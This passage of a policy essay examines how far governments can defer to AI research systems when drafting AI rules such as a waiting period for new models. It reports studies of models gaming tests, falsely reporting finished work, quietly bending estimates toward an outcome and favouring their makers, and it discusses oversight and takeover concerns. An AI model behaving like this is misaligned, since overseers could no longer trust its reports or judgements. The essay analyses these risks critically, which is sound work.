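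Public support is the easiest part to check, because a polling company can ask people. Simulated respondents would be a poor substitute, since few people have formed a view on waiting periods for AI models, and models are worst at simulating opinion on unfamiliar subjects. The automated researcher would be more useful for writing the survey. It could prepare one version that calls the rule "a two-month safety check" and another that calls it "a ban on using new technology", and the polling company could assign them at random. If support was 70% with the first wording and 40% with the second, the minister would know that the public had no settled opinion.

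Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write data-filtering code. Whoever drafts the law would have to specify whether the new model may do such work for its successor during the wait, and how much better a model must be before the rule applies. Lifland's estimates generously assume the rule applies to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if companies could use any model that fell just short of the threshold.

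In tests on policy documents, AI models often accepted claims that left out an important qualification. Laws are full of qualifications, so this is a reason for caution. The official could write fifty short cases, such as one in which an engineer asks the new model to fix one line of training code. Several lawyers and the automated researcher would then decide separately whether the draft allows each one. Disagreements would point to vague wording. A lawyer can also confirm any loophole the automated researcher finds, though there is no way to be sure it has found every one.

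Finally, the minister has to decide whether the delay is worth its cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he argues in the same essay for slowing down so that safety work can keep up. In its simplest form the comparison is:

the wait is worthwhile if: reduction in the chance of disaster × harm from a disaster > cost of the delay

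If the delay would cost $1 trillion, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $500 trillion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might put the harm a hundred times higher, which would lower the threshold to 0.002 points. An automated researcher can do this arithmetic and show which assumptions matter most. But there is no record of similar disasters to test its probabilities against, and no experiment can settle how much future generations should count. The official can check that the memo states these assumptions, but not whether its answer is right.

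### Delegating the research and keeping the strategy

Deference means relying on an AI system's conclusions without being able to check them. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers an extreme form, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building safe successors, manage other serious risks and make the strategic decisions. He thinks this would be hugely risky but may be the best option if there is very little time, and that having more time would be much better. He mostly sets aside the possibility that the systems deliberately deceive people, so his essay is largely about whether they would be good enough at the work.

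Greenblatt says that, besides being good at AI research, the systems would need to handle messy conceptual problems, foresee dangers and make good strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. Companies have strong reasons to improve skills that speed up their own research, but they may not prioritize these other skills. He therefore wants developers to work on them deliberately, so that AI systems gain these skills before more dangerous abilities. But he expects commercial pressure to solve many of the problems, particularly those that show up quickly and make AI less useful.

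People can defer to AI systems on some parts of the research and not others. If AI systems were good enough at everything except strategy, people could make the strategic choices until later systems were good enough at that too. In the waiting-period example, the automated researcher would build the simulation, collect the laws and draft the text, while the minister would decide how long the wait should be and whether to seek an agreement with China.

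This division is harder to maintain than it sounds, because whoever prepares the options makes part of the choice. A memo that compares waits of 30, 60 and 90 days leaves out a full pause, and the minister may never notice. The official can guard against this by listing the options before asking for the analysis. Greenblatt also expects human work to become too slow to compete, which would put pressure on any minister who insisted on keeping control of the strategy.

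He suggests several ways to find out whether a system is ready. Researchers could test it in a field where experts can judge the results, after removing the relevant findings from its training data. They could also check whether it reaches the same conclusions as unpublished research. Or they could vary how closely people supervise a system's training and measure how its performance on harder tasks changes. If performance hardly depended on the quality of supervision, it might also hold up on tasks that nobody can supervise well.

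The obstacle is how long the work takes to check. Greenblatt imagines systems working at 50 times human speed, which would fit more than eight years of one person's work into a 60-day wait. He expects that people could take many months or even years to check several years' worth of mostly conceptual work.

Greenblatt mostly rejects the common objection that experts on AI safety disagree too much for anyone to know what good judgement to train a system towards. He thinks the judgement of many thoughtful people in the field would be good enough, and that poor choices might make the work perhaps five times slower without ruining it. Developers could also combine several ways of reasoning, and human researchers would face the same disagreements. This answer works better for research than for legislation, because a research programme can pursue several approaches at once and drop the ones that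 fail, while a law can set only one waiting period at a time.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, are more worried about honest mistakes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they consider a plan in which agents do more and more of the alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend) and combine the results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe. They argue that the estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

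Training removes the errors people notice. Suppose a system's reports contain 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Training on reviewers' feedback removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, which leaves 8 obvious and 20 subtle. The reports are much better, but the share of errors that reviewers are likely to miss has risen from 20% to 71%. An official who judged the reports by how rarely reviewers found a mistake would trust them too much.

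Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses a file name that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite developers' reports that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such failures fairly easily, so these figures are better evidence that the systems misreport their work than that reviewers would miss it.

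Good studies can also lead to a bad conclusion if they share a flaw. Suppose ten studies find that a 60-day wait is long enough, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same simulation, and it has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that would make every one of them wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues point out that many shared assumptions are much harder to spot than this one, especially when agents can produce hundreds of studies.

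These are arguments, not experimental results, and most of them apply to human research too. Bowkis and colleagues accept that, but expect the errors to be harder to find in AI research. A stronger reply for governance is that many policies allow a second attempt. Their argument depends heavily on the risk that a company that wrongly judges a dangerous model to be safe may not get another chance. A government can lengthen a waiting period that proves too short, provided nothing irreversible has happened. Their warning therefore applies most strongly to the decision at the end of the wait about whether the new model is safe to use. An error in how the law defines "data filtering" would usually be easier to correct.

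They suggest testing agents on finished projects the agents have not seen, and on predicting groups of related events, which would show whether the agents account for shared causes of error. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check.

### The case for building better tools

Delegating too little would also be a mistake, because useful analysis would go undone. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (Gooen, 2025), Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, argues that people underrate AI's potential for strategic thinking. He notes that many of his community's most trusted analysts work from public information, and that their advantage is careful and thorough analysis, which he thinks software could reproduce.

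Gooen disputes the objection that AI only becomes good at tasks a program can check, arguing that models have also improved at writing simple, elegant and maintainable code, which is hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues have a good answer to arguments of this kind. People can recognise good writing even if they can't define it, so their feedback is still a reliable guide for training. The same is probably true of tidy code, but it is less likely to be true of a ten-year strategy for AI, where human judgement may be wrong without anyone noticing.

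Gooen also proposes testing systems directly by having them play complicated strategy games or predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation. In reply to a comment, he suggests grading today's advice in ten years, using whichever AI evaluator people trust most then, and having forecasters predict the grade now. An official could apply this to the waiting period by asking forecasters how a 2036 evaluator would rate waits of 14, 60 and 90 days. The forecasts would be available immediately, but nobody could check them for ten years, and the evaluator would still have to judge what would have happened under the waits the government did not choose.

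Forethought expects the tools to improve quickly once AI does much of the development work, because anyone willing to spend enough on computing could then build strong versions. This is plausible, since forecasters and reanalysts have already gained from better scaffolds. Forethought expects that getting people to trust the right tools will be harder. A mediocre system that ministries adopted early could become the standard, recommend itself over its rivals and be very hard to replace. To reduce that risk, Forethought suggests systems that outsiders can audit, and public evaluations by organisations with better incentives than the companies selling the tools.

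Even excellent analysis may change policy less than its supporters hope. Gooen thinks leaders' bad major decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and that somebody was usually already recommending the right course. One commenter worried that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI system needs before it could take over, and preferred systems that check knowledge to systems that plan. Gooen replied that good analysts need little power to act, so developers could restrict them heavily.

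The waiting period would give policy research a small advantage. Anthropic's version only stops the new model from working on the capabilities of future models, so the company could let it work on governance and safety during those 14 days. A stronger model would then study the consequences of AI progress before contributing to further progress. But people would know less about its weaknesses than about those of any older model.

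### When the adviser's maker is the one to be regulated

The companies that make the best automated researchers are also the ones that AI rules would bind. A ministry studying hospital rules doesn't have this problem, because hospitals don't build the leading models.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models go easier on their own makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, asked about them in 25 ways, and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable about their own company's troubles, relative to other companies' troubles, than chance could plausibly explain. They found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

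Their score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The models from xAI scored 0.15. A slant of that size is hard to see in any one answer. For example, when asked whether an accusation by OpenAI was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, a DeepSeek model answered that an unproven claim from a competitor was not enough. That answer is reasonable, and it takes many comparisons to show that a model is more likely to defend its own maker this way.

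Forecasts can be biased too. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst, and mentioned that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. It often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that its estimate was biased. GPT models showed no bias on this question, but OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI in Finke and Casper's test, so a model that passes one test may fail another. Many of the biases that Betley and colleagues found were small, and Claude probably looks worse than the other models because they developed most of their tests on it.

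Another of their tests shows how bias can enter a calculation that looks honest. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. In one run, where the estimate had to be below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the bet. An estimate of what the waiting period would cost has just as many adjustable assumptions.

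The official can check for this by submitting the same request three times, with the proposal attributed to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to nobody. The recommendation should be the same each time. When the automated researcher grades other systems' work, the official should remove the systems' names. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model than to answers labelled as coming from GPT-4o, although the same model had written all of them. Telling Claude Code to be fair removed the bias, but the same instruction did not work on OpenAI's Codex.

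Changing the names would not reveal a slant that all the companies' models share, such as a preference for light regulation of AI. To check for one, the official could ask about a similar waiting period for new medicines or aircraft and see whether the system requires stronger evidence for the AI rule. Guessing the direction of the bias and correcting for it would also be a mistake. Claude might favour the 60-day wait because Anthropic's chief executive proposed it, or oppose it because it would slow Anthropic down.

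In an earlier essay, Forethought suggested creating a non-partisan government agency that would use AI for official decisions or review how other departments use it. It also suggested that bodies with different political loyalties should each check the systems or train their own. Checking is more realistic for most governments, since few could afford to train a leading model.

### A hundred copies are not a hundred reviewers

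An official who doubts a memo could have a hundred copies of the same model review it for very little money. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, like the agents in the hospital example that all counted reports. If every reviewer's errors are about equally large, statisticians can estimate how many independent reviewers a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent reviewers, and so are a thousand. Ten people from different professions whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about five.

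These correlations are only examples, and nobody seems to have measured them for reviews of AI policy. An official could estimate them by planting errors in old memos and recording which ones each reviewer misses. Models from several companies would probably share fewer errors than copies of one model, but Bowkis and colleagues list shared training data among the causes of correlated errors, and rival companies train on much of the same text. Human reviewers have shared biases too. Adding a different kind of evidence may help most, such as the comparison of research teams with and without the new model, because it wouldn't depend on the simulation's assumptions.

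### Research and decisions

Amodei's essay set off a public argument within a day or two. Lifland welcomed the waiting period as a first step, but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Häggström (2026) compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In his view, Amodei was offering to slow to 85 when the driver needed to stop. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

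Better research could settle part of this disagreement. In September, Amodei argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day wait would slow AI down by only about a third of a year. But all of these people could accept that estimate and still disagree about what to do. They differ on how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. That is a factual question, and AI research might help answer it, though perhaps not in time. They may also differ on how much risk is acceptable in exchange for earlier cures. Voters can hold only the minister responsible for that choice, even if the minister asks an automated researcher to explain it.

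Gooen thinks the fear of losing control through delegation is often about terminology. People rely on electrical engineers without feeling that they have lost control, and he expects many strategic choices to become as uncontroversial as the design of a refrigerator. But people can easily tell when a refrigerator stops working, and they agree on what it should do. A waiting period that was slightly too short might look like a success until a disaster happened, and people would still disagree about how much delay was justified.

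Greenblatt wants people to keep control of long-term decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the world, even if AI systems take over the management of risk. His examples show that these two jobs could be hard to separate. A system told to manage the risks of AI might try to gain time by lobbying governments for a slowdown, and he leaves open how much persuasion it should be allowed to use. An automated researcher that only writes reports raises a milder form of the same problem if it has to recommend policies as well as analyse them.

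A government could also hand over decisions without choosing to. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could extend the wait for a particular model. Suppose its officials have 60 days to read a risk assessment of several thousand pages, much of it written by AI, and rely on an AI summary that ends with a recommendation. They follow the recommendation in 98 cases out of 100. The advice might be excellent, or nobody might really be checking it. To find out, the agency could occasionally plant a serious error in a summary and correct it before anyone acted on it. If the officials approved eight out of ten of these summaries, the AI system would in practice be making the decisions, even if the law gave that power to the officials.
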